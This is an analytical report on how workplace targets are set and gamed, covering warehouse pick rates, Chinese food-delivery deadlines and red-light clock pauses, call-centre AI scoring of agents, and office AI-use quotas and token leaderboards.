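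In a hypothetical case, raising the expected rate from 240 to 260 items an hour is worth $3 per worker-hour to an employer but causes $4 worth of pain, lost earnings and medical costs. The employer pays $1 of that and the worker bears $3, so the employer gains $2 by raising the rate, although the two together lose $1. Better injury data won't change the employer's decision. It will keep the lower rate only if it has to pay more than $3 of the cost or if workers can refuse the higher one.

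Workers do seem to bear a large share of the cost of injuries. Fortune (2023) reported a University of Illinois Chicago survey of 1,484 Amazon warehouse workers in which 69% said they had taken unpaid time off to recover from pain or exhaustion caused by the job. People in pain may have been more willing to fill in a 98-question online survey, so the true share could be lower. Penalties add little to Amazon's costs. Over about two years, federal safety inspectors proposed fines totaling less than $300,000 for more than 50 violations.

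Soteria is a partial test of the critic's view. If leaders had overlooked injuries when they set the pace, evidence linking speed to injuries should have led them to reconsider it. They received that evidence in 2020, refused the two main proposals, and asked for ways to reduce injuries that didn't slow the work. They may have doubted the evidence, but the reason recorded in the documents was productivity. So a conflict of interest seems to me a better explanation for the pace than a mistake, provided that speed does cause injuries.

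Some of the results were failures even by Amazon's own standards. Workers scanned barcodes off a sheet of paper, pickers left orders waiting while they hunted for a better route, and a manager improved staffing figures by recoding hours. Better measurement could reduce these failures. Not repeating the job-rotation trial on a larger scale may have been another failure, since the trial ended with fewer injuries and a higher rate. The higher rate alone was a good reason to expand it.

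## Delivery and ride-hailing apps: deadlines learned from the workers' own speed

Amazon says it bases its expected rates on what each site's workers have recently achieved. Food delivery platforms give every order its own deadline, which software calculates largely from the times of past trips. If riders break traffic rules to meet a deadline, their times go into the data used to set later deadlines.

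The best-documented case is China, where two platforms, Meituan and Ele.me, dominated the market in 2020. That year the magazine *Renwu* published a six-month investigation of their riders. In the English translation by Chuang (2020), a former Meituan station manager recalls that the longest time allowed for a three-kilometre delivery was 60 minutes in 2016, 45 in 2017 and 38 in 2018. Across the industry, the average delivery took 10 minutes less in 2019 than in 2016.

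### How a fast trip shortens the next deadline

*Inductive Graph Transformer for Delivery Time Estimation* (2022) sets out the prediction problem in its basic form. The record of each past order holds the retailer, the start and end points, the time of payment and how long the delivery took. Software looks for patterns that connect the other entries to the delivery time, and uses them to predict how long a new order will take. None of these entries shows whether the rider stopped at red lights. If the platform adds a margin to the prediction and uses the total as the deadline, a simple rule can describe what happens next:

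new deadline = old deadline + ½ × (riders' average time + 2 − old deadline)

This moves the deadline halfway towards the recent average plus a two-minute margin. Suppose a trip takes 37 minutes if the rider obeys traffic rules, and the deadline starts at 40. Being late is expensive and delays are hard to predict, so riders try to arrive six minutes before the deadline, and they run red lights or ride against traffic to do it.

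| Round | Deadline | Riders' average time | Next deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 34 | 38 |
| 2 | 38 | 32 | 36 |
| 3 | 36 | 30 | 34 |
| 4 | 34 | 28 | 32 |

From the third round on, a rider who obeys the rules is late. The deadline keeps falling as long as the riders' six-minute cushion is larger than the software's two-minute margin. If nobody can make the trip in under 26 minutes, the deadline eventually settles at 28 minutes, compared with 39 if everyone had obeyed the rules.

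Unlike a Soviet factory manager, whose next target depended on his own factory's output, a rider has almost no reason to hold back. If 1,000 riders supply the data, a rider who takes 37 minutes instead of 28 in the fourth round raises the average by about half a second and arrives three minutes late.

The deadlines may also have fallen for reasons other than riders' own speed. The station manager learned of the cuts from notices telling stations to speed up, so somebody at Meituan had evidently decided on the new limits. Better dispatching can also shorten deliveries without anyone riding faster. And the app based some deadlines on routes that were illegal to ride. Riders told *Renwu* that it sent them against the traffic, and a video blogger who tried the job found that it gave her walking directions and calculated her time from them. No study appears to separate these causes, so it is unclear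 how much of the fall came from riders' own speed.

More accurate predictions don't solve the problem. *MRGRP* (2025) describes a model that Meituan trained on 10 million real courier routes. The model reduced the average error in predicted arrival times by about 15%. But accuracy is measured against what riders actually do, so if they habitually run a red light, a model that expects them to stop there will be less accurate.

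### Pressing "delivered" too early

Freelance riders told *Renwu* that they lost half the delivery fee if they were even a minute late. Legal Daily (2022) describes a part-time rider who had decided to obey the traffic rules. The app gave her 45 minutes to collect fried chicken 5.9 kilometres away and take it another 2.7 kilometres. She needed 40 minutes to reach the shop, delivered the order 11 minutes late, and lost 3.8 yuan of a 4.8-yuan fee. Restaurants cause delays too. A rider told Seow and Zhang (2021), reporting for the news agency AFP, that his deadline included the cooking time and that riders took the blame if the food was late.

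The simplest way to avoid a late record is to press "delivered" before handing over the order. Some riders did this while queuing for a lift, risking a 500-yuan fine if the customer complained. In a 74-storey tower in Chongqing with one service lift for riders, the queue could take 10 or 15 minutes. Pressing early keeps that wait out of the data, so the software may give the next rider too little time for that building.

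Ele.me handled this better by giving riders a separate button to press when they reached the building, so they could complete the order after handing over the food. This gave them less reason to lie and recorded the wait.

Other tactics made riders faster but made riding more dangerous. A national standard introduced in 2019 limits electric scooters to 25 kilometres an hour, but none of the more than 30 riders *Renwu* interviewed had a scooter that met it. Their scooters typically reached about 40.

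### Accident figures

According to the Chinese original in 人物 (*Renwu*), traffic accidents killed or injured a delivery rider in Shanghai every two and a half days in the first half of 2017. Sun Ping, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences who had been in contact with nearly 100 riders, told the magazine that shorter deadlines were the main reason accidents had risen.

The published accident counts are weak evidence for this. Sina Online's *Delivery rider's solution* (2020) gives 117 accidents involving couriers and food delivery in Shanghai in 2017, with 9 people killed and 134 injured. Legal Daily reports 325 in the first half of 2019 and just over 400 in all of 2020. It treats the second figure as an increase on the first, but the first covers six months and the second about a year, so the monthly number fell. None of the counts comes with the number of orders, which was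 growing quickly before the pandemic.

There is somewhat better evidence about why riders run red lights. A national survey in 2024 found that they did so mainly because they were inexperienced, had taken on more orders than they could handle, or had been delayed, for example by a slow restaurant, according to the Workers' Daily (工人日报) article *配送遇红灯计时即暂停，骑手“超时焦虑”迎来新解* (2026). The last two reasons fit Sun's explanation, and so does the first if newcomers ride more slowly and get the same deadlines.

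### From the "strictest algorithm" to service points

The platforms responded to the *Renwu* report within days. Ele.me let customers tick a box to say they would wait another five or ten minutes, which many people criticised as shifting responsibility to customers. Meituan promised riders eight minutes of flexibility and longer deadlines in bad weather.

In guidance issued in July 2021, China's market regulator and six other government bodies told platforms not to assess riders by "the strictest algorithm". Platforms were to use a middle value for requirements such as order numbers and on-time rates, and to relax delivery times where appropriate. This rules out basing everyone's deadline on the fastest riders. Deadlines could still fall, though, because the rule in the example already uses the average delivery time, which falls when most riders hurry. In Legal Daily's article, published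 more than a year after the guidance, a rider still described deadlines based on his riding the wrong way up a street.

The next major change was to the penalty for lateness. In December 2024 Meituan promised to replace fines with a points system by the end of 2025, according to TechNode's *Meituan addresses rider conditions with pledge to end delivery time penalties* (2024). In September 2025 Ele.me signed an agreement with its riders that included phasing out the fines, according to Sixth Tone's *Never Too Late*. One rider told China Daily that the penalties disappeared in early 2026 and that he now carried at most six or seven orders at a time, down from as many as 12.

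Points can still cost riders money. A Meituan rider told China Daily that late deliveries lowered her service score, and that the system didn't prioritize riders with low scores when assigning orders. If a rider used to lose 3 yuan for a late delivery, and now misses out on a later 5-yuan order because of her lower score, she is worse off and less able to tell why. No published figures compare riders' earnings under the two systems.

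### Stopping the clock at red lights

In January 2022 a Meituan rider in Beijing suggested on the company's online forum that the app should add a minute to delivery times for every traffic light. *等红灯不再扣时间，系统开始替骑手“停表”* (马江博说趋势, 2026), a commentator's history of the idea, reports that Meituan began adding the average wait that year, first in Shenzhen and then nationwide. The average is too short when a rider has longer waits than usual. In an example from *红灯停表之后，外卖平台还要从哪里抢时间？* (虎嗅网, 2026), published by the business site Huxiu, the software allows 40 seconds for a junction where the rider waits 100, and he has to make up the other 60.

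On 31 July 2026 Meituan and the police in Suzhou, a city near Shanghai, started a more exact system at about 1,100 junctions. The app uses live traffic-light data from the police, along with the rider's position and route, to detect when he is waiting at a red light. It then extends the deadline of every order he is carrying by the length of the wait. In August, Meituan, JD and Alibaba's Taobao Flash jointly announced that they would stop counting time at red lights, according to Sixth Tone's *China Tests Pausing Countdowns for Delivery Riders at Red Lights* (2026). Acting together matters because a platform that allowed more time on its own could lose customers to a faster rival.

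The first results are Suzhou police figures in a state television report, 央视新闻's *缓解骑手“时间焦虑” 外卖“红灯停表”试点满月成效显著* (2026). Over almost a month, red-light violations by riders in urban Suzhou fell by 27.5% compared with a period of the same length before the launch, and accidents involving riders fell by 12.4%. The whole city had more than 6,800 such accidents in the first half of 2026, or about one for every ten riders. At that rate, a 12.4% fall would mean about 140 fewer accidents a month, which is probably too large a drop to be due to chance alone.

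But the police reported no comparison with a similar area that lacked the system, and the weather, the number of orders or stricter enforcement could have contributed. In Beijing, for example, Meituan launched the feature while monitoring riders for traffic violations. Riders with too many violations had to attend training in person or lose access to orders the following week. Comparing connected junctions in Suzhou with unconnected ones nearby would give a better estimate of the system's effect.

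The system, which stops the delivery clock at red lights, also doesn't cover some riders. After it had run for a month in Beijing, a rider pointed out that it worked only with the app's own navigation switched on, which many experienced riders never use because they know their area, according to the Beijing Daily (北京日报) article *“红灯停表”让守规矩的骑手不再“吃亏”* (2026). Riders who do use the navigation still have a reason to run a light, since getting through sooner leaves time for another paid order.

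It's also unclear whether riders will keep the time they have gained. *“红灯停表”试点征求建议，美团：安全和收入不应成为骑手的选择题* (陈, 2026) reports that Meituan told riders the great majority of orders gained less than two minutes. 虎嗅网 warns that the dispatch software could use those minutes to give riders more orders at once, leaving them as rushed as before. It recommends tracking how many orders riders carry and deliver per hour, along with their income. The platform could also shorten the basic estimate, which already includes an average wait at lights, and riders would see only the minutes added at each junction.

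Riders helped correct this target. In August 2025, when Meituan was giving bonuses for not running red lights, one rider asked why a platform that could detect a wait at a light couldn't allow for it in the deadline. The company says it has held more than 1,600 meetings with riders. But it decides which suggestions to adopt, and this one took four and a half years to go from the forum to being used in Suzhou.

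### Logging off together

Ride-hailing apps usually set the driver's pay rather than a deadline, and raise fares when there are too few drivers for the number of passengers. The software counts the drivers who are logged in, so drivers can create a shortage by logging out. In 2019 the Washington television station WJLA reported that Uber and Lyft drivers waiting at Reagan National Airport switched off their apps together several times a night, shortly before planes landed. They logged back in when the fare had risen enough, so passengers paid more even though the airport had as many drivers as before.

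Drivers can also meet a target for accepting trips without driving them all. A driver who has to accept 90% of requests can accept an unwanted one and then stay put until the passenger cancels. If he does this with 10 requests out of 100 and refuses another 10, he has accepted 90 and driven 80. *Hands on the Wheel* (Möhlmann and Zalmanson, 2017) describes Uber drivers on shared rides who picked up the first passenger and then logged off so that the software couldn't send them more passengers.

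Workers can also log off to bargain. *The Algorithmic-Human Manager* (Kumar and Narayanan, 2026) describes a strike encountered during fieldwork in Delhi. The strikers worked for a quick-commerce company, which delivers groceries within minutes from small local warehouses. They said the company had cut their pay while giving new recruits more for the same work. They switched off their IDs and stopped taking orders, and some workers whose pay hadn't changed joined them. The company raised the pay and the strike ended. Unlike the airport drivers, these workers were withdrawing their labour, so the software's count of available workers was correct.

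### Output limits among people who rarely meet

Unlike a log-off, which lasts minutes or hours, an output limit has to hold every day. The men in the Hawthorne wiring room could see who was working too fast and hit him on the arm. A delivery rider can't see most of the people whose times help to set his deadline, and has no way to punish them for hurrying. New riders also keep joining. Meituan registered 336,000 of them during the first months of the pandemic, and someone who needs the money this week has little reason to respect a limit that would benefit them, if at all, months later.

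Online groups replace some of what the shop floor provided. *外卖骑手最想“减压”希望成立行业协会* (张, 2020), a Beijing newspaper report, describes a riders' alliance on the messaging app WeChat whose members helped one another when a battery ran out and sometimes met for meals. Another organiser, Chen, ran 16 WeChat groups for 8,000 riders in Beijing, according to The China Project's *In China, delivery workers struggle against a rigged system*. Such groups can spread advice quickly and announce a time to log off, but they are much less able to check how fast anyone is riding.

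Workers' chat groups are also easy to break up. The Chinese authorities, who prohibit independent unions, arrested Chen. Managers run other groups. During a typhoon in 2019, a station supervisor in Shanghai used a WeChat group to tell riders that nobody could take leave for three days, and they acknowledged the order one after another. In India, one person told Kumar and Narayanan that management often controls workers' WhatsApp groups and can remove anyone who complains.

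Physical meeting places still seem to matter. The Washington drivers were waiting at the same airport, and quick-commerce workers collect orders from shared warehouses. A short conversation revived output limits in Cardella and Depew's small groups, but no one has tested whether a chat among thousands of strangers could do the same.

### Two Indian studies

The Delhi strike is one observation in a study from IIT Madras, an Indian technical university. Kumar and Narayanan interviewed 16 gig workers in and around Delhi and Bengaluru, along with 21 platform executives, business leaders and worker advocates. Drivers complained that the app recorded a late start after five minutes even when traffic had held them up. One interviewee described a warehouse that reportedly kept enforcing its targets during a flood. Most workers thought that people, such as a supervisor or "a team in Bangalore", made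 the app's decisions. They mainly used the app's chat support but wanted to reach a person when a problem affected their pay.

The study covered only 16 workers, so it can't show how common any of this is. It also includes second-hand accounts and has no platform records to check them against. For instance, some workers believed the app slowed down their orders as they approached a bonus. The slowdown could have been deliberate, or demand may have dropped at that hour, and only the company's data could show which.

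*When Algorithms Manage Humans* (Arunkumar, Nivethitha and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 464 Indian workers in food delivery, ride-hailing and parcel delivery. It asked about support such as training and fair pay, whether workers felt that they and the platform had lasting obligations to each other, how closely the app controlled them, and how well they performed. The estimated effect of support on performance through that sense of obligation was 0.088 for the quarter of workers under the least control, 0.041 for the middle half and 0.092 for the quarter under the most.

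The proposed explanation is that strict control works when the rules are clear, while moderate control leaves people guessing. But the survey measured how strict the control was, not how clear the rules were, so it can't test this. Everyone answered only once, and people who stay on a strict platform may differ from those who leave. The results also depend heavily on the statistical method. The average effect of support on wellbeing was negative (−0.052) in a conventional regression but positive (0.094) in the more flexible model the researchers preferred. A platform could test the explanation by showing a random half of its workers how it calculates their deadlines, without changing the deadlines.

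## Call centres: when software also scores the quality of the work

Delivery apps time a rider's trip but record little about how safely he rode. An obvious way to fix a target that counts only speed is to measure the rest of the job too. Call centres have taken this idea furthest, with software that can now transcribe and grade every conversation a worker has.

### Short calls and how agents got them

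The older target is average handling time, the average time an agent spends on a call, including writing it up afterwards. An agent can lower it by solving problems faster or by hanging up on customers. Brown and colleagues (2005), in *Statistical Analysis of a Telephone Call Center*, studied a bank's call centre where 7% of calls in the first ten months of 1999 lasted less than 10 seconds. The manager discovered that agents were hanging up on customers to get extra rest. The centre took steps against this in October, and the share fell to 2% in the last two months of the year.

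The average call lasted 185 seconds before the correction and 200 seconds after it. If a call cut off by an agent lasted about 5 seconds and other calls didn't change, the fall in hang-ups explains about 10 of the 15 extra seconds. Average call length alone would therefore have made the centre look worse when its agents hung up on fewer people. Brown and colleagues write that such hang-ups often result from incentives that overemphasise short calls or the number of calls.

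Agents can also transfer difficult callers or send them back to the queue. *Call avoidance*, a guide for managers from the software company Twilio, notes that agents who do this have short handling times but high transfer rates, so tracking transfers as well can expose them. *A Novel Semi-supervised Framework for Call Center Agent Malpractice Detection* (2021) lists other tricks, including deliberately dialling fax lines, leaving long silences and keeping customers on hold for no reason. The centre it describes had one supervisor for 20 agents, who handled about 1,000 calls a day between them. At two minutes a call, listening to one day's calls would have taken over 33 hours.

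A speed target can do harm even when nobody cheats. *Decentering Technology in the Datafied Workplace* (Dencik, Brand and Metcalfe, 2026) draws on interviews with 34 call-centre workers in the United Kingdom and Greece, held in 2022 and early 2023. Grace, who worked for the telecoms company BT, remembered an older adviser whose cases took longer because he tended to listen to the customer before starting on the work. The company eventually pushed him out.

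### What AI scoring adds

Human reviewers typically check less than 5% of calls, according to *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* (Mayilvaghanan, Gupta and Kumar, 2026). A language model can read the transcript of every call, write coaching notes and answer yes-or-no questions, such as whether the agent acknowledged the customer's concern. Many centres also use sentiment analysis, which estimates a speaker's mood from their words or voice. Cox Communications and Teleperformance use AI ratings of agents' empathy in performance reviews, according to USC Annenberg.

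Renzo Bahala, a trainee at the outsourcing company Concentrix in the Philippines, described one such system to the news site Rest of World. It scored his tone, pitch and use of positive language, whether he interrupted the caller, how long he kept people on hold and how quickly he solved the problem. He lost points for stuttering or straying from the script. His base pay was fixed, but he could lose his incentive pay or his job if his scores stayed low. He also had a speed target, an average of five to seven minutes a call. By lunchtime he had taken as many calls as in a full shift at his previous employer, where people checked calls at random.

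The employer is trying to measure care as well as speed, as Frederick Taylor's managers did with the bicycle-ball inspectors. Taylor's managers could check the inspectors' work against a right answer, but nobody knows the right empathy score for a phone call.

Grading every call removes the luck of the sample. Suppose 80% of an agent's calls are good. A reviewer who listens to five calls at random will find all five good about a third of the time, and three or fewer good about a quarter of the time. Software that grades 1,000 calls correctly will nearly always put her within three points of 80%. But if it scores her accent as rudeness and fails one in ten of her good calls, her score will settle at around 72%, and grading more calls won't correct the error.

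Mayilvaghanan and Gupta's team tested for errors of this kind by giving 18 language models 3,000 real transcripts and changing details that should not affect the verdict. For example, they swapped the agent's name or replaced "I see" with "I am so incredibly sorry to hear that". Between 5.4% and 13.0% of verdicts flipped. The measure counts flips in both directions, so it shows that verdicts are inconsistent but not who is disadvantaged.

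Telling the model about an agent's past performance flipped the most verdicts, up to 16.4%. A bad month could therefore affect an agent's score for the next one, unless the employer keeps old scores out of the model's instructions. Explicitly telling the models to be fair helped only modestly. All three researchers worked at Observe.AI, which sells call-centre software, so they had no obvious reason to exaggerate the problem.

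### The UK survey of telecoms and finance

*AI Now Scores Every Call, and Workers Cannot See the Rules* (Pannini and Benassi, 2026) reports on a November 2025 survey of more than 700 workers and interviews with union representatives from eight call centres. In the survey, 81.3% of agents in telecoms and finance were under constant voice recording. Pannini and Benassi say this typically includes sentiment analysis, but the 81.3% figure is for recording, so the share of agents with a sentiment score may be lower.

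Union representatives said that measures related to sentiment could change the variable part of an agent's pay by up to 40%. An agent with £2,000 a month in fixed pay and £300 in variable pay could therefore lose up to £120, a substantial cut of about 5% of total pay, without anyone being able to explain why.

Some workers reported that their performance scores had dropped without explanation after the software arrived. Managers and developers usually told them that the software analysed only the technical content of a call. Many representatives doubted this, and suspected that it also scored tone and might penalise certain accents or neurodivergent workers. Another possible explanation is that the software picked up real faults that supervisors had missed because they heard only a sample of calls. An employer could test these explanations by having people grade some of the same calls without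 seeing the software's scores.

### Performing for the score

Cresta's *How to gamify (not game) with Generative AI in the contact center* argues that measuring more cures gaming. Cresta, which sells this kind of software, claims that agents can't fool generative AI because it understands the context of a conversation. The software probably catches crude tricks. For example, a model can detect from the transcript of a nine-second call that nobody helped the customer.

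Bahala's account suggests that agents find subtler ways to game the scoring. He said he nudged callers towards answers that scored well, such as "yes", "perfect" and "great". A caller who says "perfect" may be pleased, or may be answering a question worded to get that reply. In Greece, a Teleperformance worker called Luca told Dencik and her colleagues that "you are meant to please the system" rather than help the caller. One of Luca's colleagues described people putting heavy objects on their keyboards so that the computer would record them as active.

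The evidence that agents perform for a sentiment score is only anecdotal. Bahala is one trainee describing his own calls, and Luca was talking about the system in general. No study appears to have measured how many agents do this or how much it raises their scores. Employers could look for it by checking their records for customers who called again about the same problem. If sentiment scores rise for six months and repeat calls don't fall, agents have probably learned to raise their scores without getting better at the job.

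Scoring agents on how closely they follow a script and on their voice may also make them sound less human. Outsource Accelerator, an outsourcing news site, reports that some callers now suspect human agents are bots, and that an official of the Communications Workers of America links this to strict scripting and voice monitoring.

### Keeping the formula secret

If agents coach callers to say "perfect" because they know it scores well, the employer could stop telling them what scores well. Manheim (2023), in *Building less-flawed metrics*, argues that people can't game a measure they don't know, and that if they understand its purpose they may pursue that purpose instead. Similarly, students know the subject of an exam but not the questions, and teachers write new ones each year.

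The formula behind a call-centre score is harder to keep secret. Manheim expects secrecy to wear off as people receive results and work out what produced them. An agent who takes 50 calls a day and sees a score for each could steer callers towards the word "perfect" in half of them, and might know within a week or two whether it helps. Scoring every call gives agents far more chances to discover the formula than an occasional review did. *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020), an earlier version of the article, adds that knowing what kinds of questions usually come up can give some people an unfair advantage. In a call centre, that would favour agents with experienced friends.

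Keeping the scoring formula secret does the most harm to agents who aren't trying to game it. When an agent's score drops, she can't tell whether she skipped a line of the script, sounded tired, or the software transcribed her words wrongly, so she can't improve or show that the software is wrong. Secrecy also hurts the employer, because agents with a Glasgow accent are the most likely to notice that a formula penalises it.

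Pannini and Benassi found that many managers in Britain had only a limited understanding of how the software worked, so the secrecy there may not be a deliberate defence against gaming. If neither agents nor managers understand the formula, its errors can go uncorrected for a long time.

### Random weights, more measures and rules fixed afterwards

Manheim also suggests making part of the formula random. A call centre could announce that it scores speed and quality but choose their weights at random at the end of the month, so that agents would gain less by concentrating on one. But pay would then depend partly on luck. Suppose one agent gets 90 for speed and 70 for quality, another gets the reverse, and the bonus requires an overall score of 80. With equal weights, both get the bonus. If speed happens to get a weight of 70%, the first agent scores 84 and the second 76, so only the first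 gets the bonus.

Using several measures is less arbitrary, and it works when a trick that improves one measure worsens another, as transferring callers does. Manheim warns that adding measures may achieve little if people can exploit them all in the same way. For example, a sentiment score and a positive-language score both rise when an agent fills a call with cheerful phrases. A count of repeat calls would add more, because a customer whose broadband still doesn't work may call again however cheerful the agent was.

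Each new measure also gives workers another target they can miss. Shane, who worked for BT, told Dencik and her colleagues that agents might start with 10 or 11 targets and end up with as many as 16. The requirements can also conflict. Rhys, another BT worker, knew nearly all the company's processes but still had to follow scripts that lengthened his calls, though managers wanted short calls. BT also measured whether people took breaks on schedule, so an agent whose call ran into a scheduled break could lose points for staying on the line.

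Under the last option, the employer decides which results count after the work is done. If sentiment scores have jumped but repeat calls haven't fallen, it can ignore the sentiment scores, and agents who expect this have less reason to inflate them. But an agent who really became kinder to callers loses the credit, and a manager could choose whichever measure favours a friend. To limit favouritism, Manheim recommends announcing the possible measures in advance and letting someone uninvolved make the final choice. Even then, nobody would know during the month what will earn a bonus.

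These options seem poorly suited to scores that affect pay, because they discourage gaming by making it harder for every agent to know what to do. An arrangement closer to an exam would be less harmful to workers. The employer would publish what the software looks for, explain each low score, and keep secret only which calls a person will check. Manheim also suggests using measures for feedback instead of rewards, for example to find strong performers who could mentor others. If the sentiment score had not affected pay, Bahala would have had less reason to try to get callers to say "perfect".

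### Letting a manager correct the machine

In some of the British call centres, agents could ask a manager to review a call the software had marked down, but in others a review was hard to get. Pannini and Benassi found that feelings about sentiment analysis appeared less negative where workers could easily challenge a score and a manager could correct it. Workplaces that allow this may be better run in other ways too, and less negative feelings don't prove that the scores became more accurate. Still, unlike secrecy, reviews give the employer a record of the software's mistakes.

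Reviewing only disputed calls takes much less time than reviewing all of them. If agents in the centre with 1,000 calls a day challenged 5% of their scores, listening to those 50 calls would take an hour and 40 minutes a day. That is a lot of time for one supervisor, but a trained reviewer could manage it.

Some employers are removing the people who could do this. Ivan Peregrina, who reviewed calls at a centre in the Philippines, said that AI had replaced him and the rest of a team of more than 70 quality analysts, according to Hiru News. Workers also seldom get a say before employers introduce the software. In many of the British cases, employers consulted them only after deciding to adopt it. In a South Korean union survey of 168 call-centre workers, summarised by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, only 1.5% reported any consultation between workers and management about introducing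 AI, although some respondents worked at centres that had not introduced it.

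## AI-use quotas in offices: a measured case of padding and its correction

Call centres use AI to grade work, while employers in other offices have begun to count how much AI their employees use, and some set a minimum. Managers choose these quotas, software counts the use, and any warning or fine depends on that count. The software also stores what employees typed, so researchers can see how employees reached their totals. Researchers studying machine shops and warehouses mostly had to rely on what workers told them.

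The best evidence comes from *When Less Is More*, a study of a company that cut its monthly quota from 200 AI queries to 100. The company sells medical devices across China and employs about 9,000 people. In March 2025 it gave its roughly 5,000 non-production staff an AI assistant that could search its technical documents, customer records and regulatory files. With it, a salesperson could prepare a customer profile and pitch for a hospital visit in about 10 minutes, instead of 40 to 60. By the end of the month, only 14.8% of employees had tried the assistant.

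### Two hundred queries a month

On 31 March the chief executive's office ordered all of these employees to send at least 200 queries a month. Anyone who fell short got a formal warning the first time, and repeated failures brought a fine of 200 yuan, about 2% of average monthly pay. The assistant's screen showed each employee's running total.

The share of employees who had ever used the assistant rose to 46% by the end of April and 59.1% by the end of June. The order applied to every branch at once, so there was no comparison group, but little else could plausibly have tripled the number of users in a month. Still, four in ten employees had never used the assistant after three months of the quota. Either some branches enforced it loosely or many people accepted the fine.

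Employees who did use the assistant aimed for the target. Of their monthly query totals above zero, 12% were exactly 200 and 95% were no higher than 220. They sent about 3% of the month's queries on each working day in the first half of the month, and 7% to 8% on each of the last few days. These patterns alone don't prove padding, since employees could have saved real questions until the deadline, but 31% of the queries were repeats or had nothing to do with work, such as a request for a groom's wedding speech and a question about whether an air fryer would destroy the omega-3 in fish.

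### A muddled announcement and a natural experiment

After three months, branches told headquarters that employees found the quota time-consuming and hard to meet. Headquarters cut it from 200 to 100 in July without looking at what anyone had typed. It announced the cut in a memo rather than a formal notice, and some branches treated the memo as binding while others waited for written instructions. Of the 42 branches in the main analysis, 19 switched in July and eight more by December. The other 15 were still enforcing the old quota at the end of the year.

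This confusion let the researchers compare employees who faced different quotas in the same month. Suppose average use fell from 110 queries to 78 in a branch that switched to the lower quota, and from 110 to 107 in a branch that kept the old one. Something that affected the whole company, such as a holiday, could explain the drop of 3. Use in the branch that switched fell by 29 more, and that difference is the estimated effect of the cut. The researchers used a statistical model to make this comparison for all branches together and to measure each employee against their own earlier months.

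| Outcome, per employee per month | Estimated effect of the cut | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All queries | −28.7 | −42.9 to −16.9 |
| Repeated or off-task queries | −26.0 | −33.1 to −19.0 |
| Work-related queries, not repeated | −2.7 | −14.2 to 7.5 |
| Sales (sales staff only) | +7% | about 1% to 15% |

The total number of queries fell by 30% of its average, which was only about 96 per employee because it included people who sent none. Padding made up about 90% of the fall, and its share of queries dropped to 18%. Employees still aimed for the quota, and 11% of active users sent exactly 100 queries, but a quarter now exceeded the quota by more than 10%, compared with 5% before.

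Work-related queries changed little on average because two groups moved in opposite directions. Employees who had hovered around 200 sent about 39 fewer padded queries a month and 20 fewer work-related ones. Everyone else sent about 13 fewer padded queries and 14 more work-related ones. The 20 work-related queries that the first group stopped sending may have been useful, or employees may have invented them to fill the quota and worded them to sound like work.

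### How the study recognised padding

The researchers counted a query as repeated only if it exactly matched one that the same employee had sent earlier that month. A language model sorted every query into clearly work-related, weakly work-related, or personal and off-task. The researchers gave it the query text and the employee's job, branch and department, but not the date or the quota in force, so its sorting could not directly favour the lower quota. Three people sorted a random sample of 1,000 queries into the same categories. The model's agreement with their majority verdict was 0.815, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

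This agreement shows that the model applied the categories much as people would, but the categories don't measure whether a query was useful. A query containing only a product name could count as clearly work-related, and so could a sensible question whose answer the worker never read. A repeated query didn't count as a repeat if the worker changed a single character. The true share of padding was therefore probably above 31%. Some repeats were wrongly counted as padding, because people also repeat a question when the first answer is poor. But repeats clustered near the deadline and became rarer when the quota fell, although the assistant hadn't changed.

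Disguised padding could bias the estimated effect of the cut in either direction. If it fell along with obvious padding, padding made up even more than 90% of the decline. But employees who had to produce only 100 queries may have disguised their padding more carefully, in which case some of the apparent improvement came from better disguise.

Local personnel departments decided when to switch, which could also have biased the results, since branches that switched sooner may have been better run in other ways. Before the switch, these branches did not differ significantly from the rest, and use was following similar trends. But the 19 branches that switched in July had only three full months under the old quota in which to compare trends. When the researchers allowed each branch its own trend, the estimated loss of work-related queries grew to 8.7 a month and padding's share of the decline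 fell to about 73%.

The sales result is the least certain. It covers just over 500 people in eight branches, though dropping any one branch made little difference. The 7% gain is also large for the time saved. If a padded query takes two minutes, sending 28 fewer a month saves less than an hour. In the study's data, each additional padded query is associated with about 0.025% lower sales, so 28 fewer would predict a gain of about 0.7%. The rest of the gain could have come from a calmer end of the month, if that is when salespeople close their deals, or from another change in the branches that switched. A true gain of 1% or 2% would be easier to explain and falls within the confidence interval.

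### Token leaderboards at Meta and Amazon

AI companies measure and bill for use in tokens, pieces of text that average about three-quarters of a word. In early 2026, some technology executives praised high token use as the mark of a strong employee, and running up one's token count became known as "tokenmaxxing".

A Meta employee built a leaderboard called "Claudeonomics", after Anthropic's AI model Claude. It covered more than 85,000 colleagues and gave the heaviest users titles such as "Token Legend" (Munis, 2026, *A Meta employee created a dashboard so coworkers can compete*). Staff used more than 60 trillion tokens in 30 days. The top user averaged 281 billion, which could have cost Meta more than $1.4 million at a list price of $5 per million tokens. Some employees had AI agents work for hours to raise their totals. The leaderboard came down two days after the press reported on it.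 The notice that replaced it gave leaked data as the reason and did not mention padding. Meta said the employee had decided to take it down.

Amazon's KiroRank scored staff on their use of Kiro, the company's AI coding tool. An Amazon spokesperson told Mediaweek that a group of employees had created KiroRank and that it was never a formal or approved tool. But a score can work as a target even if management never sets it as one. *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Amazon had told employees that token use wouldn't affect their performance reviews, but several worried that managers were watching it anyway. Some employees assigned AI agents unnecessary tasks to climb the ranking. One told 404 Media about cheating after management had complained of too little AI use.

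Fortune (2026) reported that Amazon shut down KiroRank on 29 May. Amazon's announcement said KiroRank had achieved its goal of encouraging people to use AI, but several employees suspected that the real reasons were cheating and cost.

Employees have no reason to exceed a quota, but on a leaderboard a coworker can always overtake them, so it is never safe to stop. Because a leaderboard has no target for managers to lower, they have to change what it counts or take it down.

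### Padding and plain cost

No one has published a count of how much token use at Meta or Amazon was padding, and the size of the bill doesn't show it. An engineer who runs ten agents overnight on a hard problem may be spending the money well. Someone who uses the most expensive model to write a routine email wastes money without gaming anything.

Much of the retreat from tokenmaxxing was about cost. ABC News' *A flex in corporate America, AI 'tokenmaxxing' fades* (2026) quotes Jue Wang, a consultant at Bain & Company, who said that clients' token costs had been doubling almost every other month. In her example, $200 a month for each of 20,000 developers adds up to an unplanned $4 million a month. *Tokenminimizing* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AT&T, Meta, Uber and Walmart were capping their employees' AI use by June.

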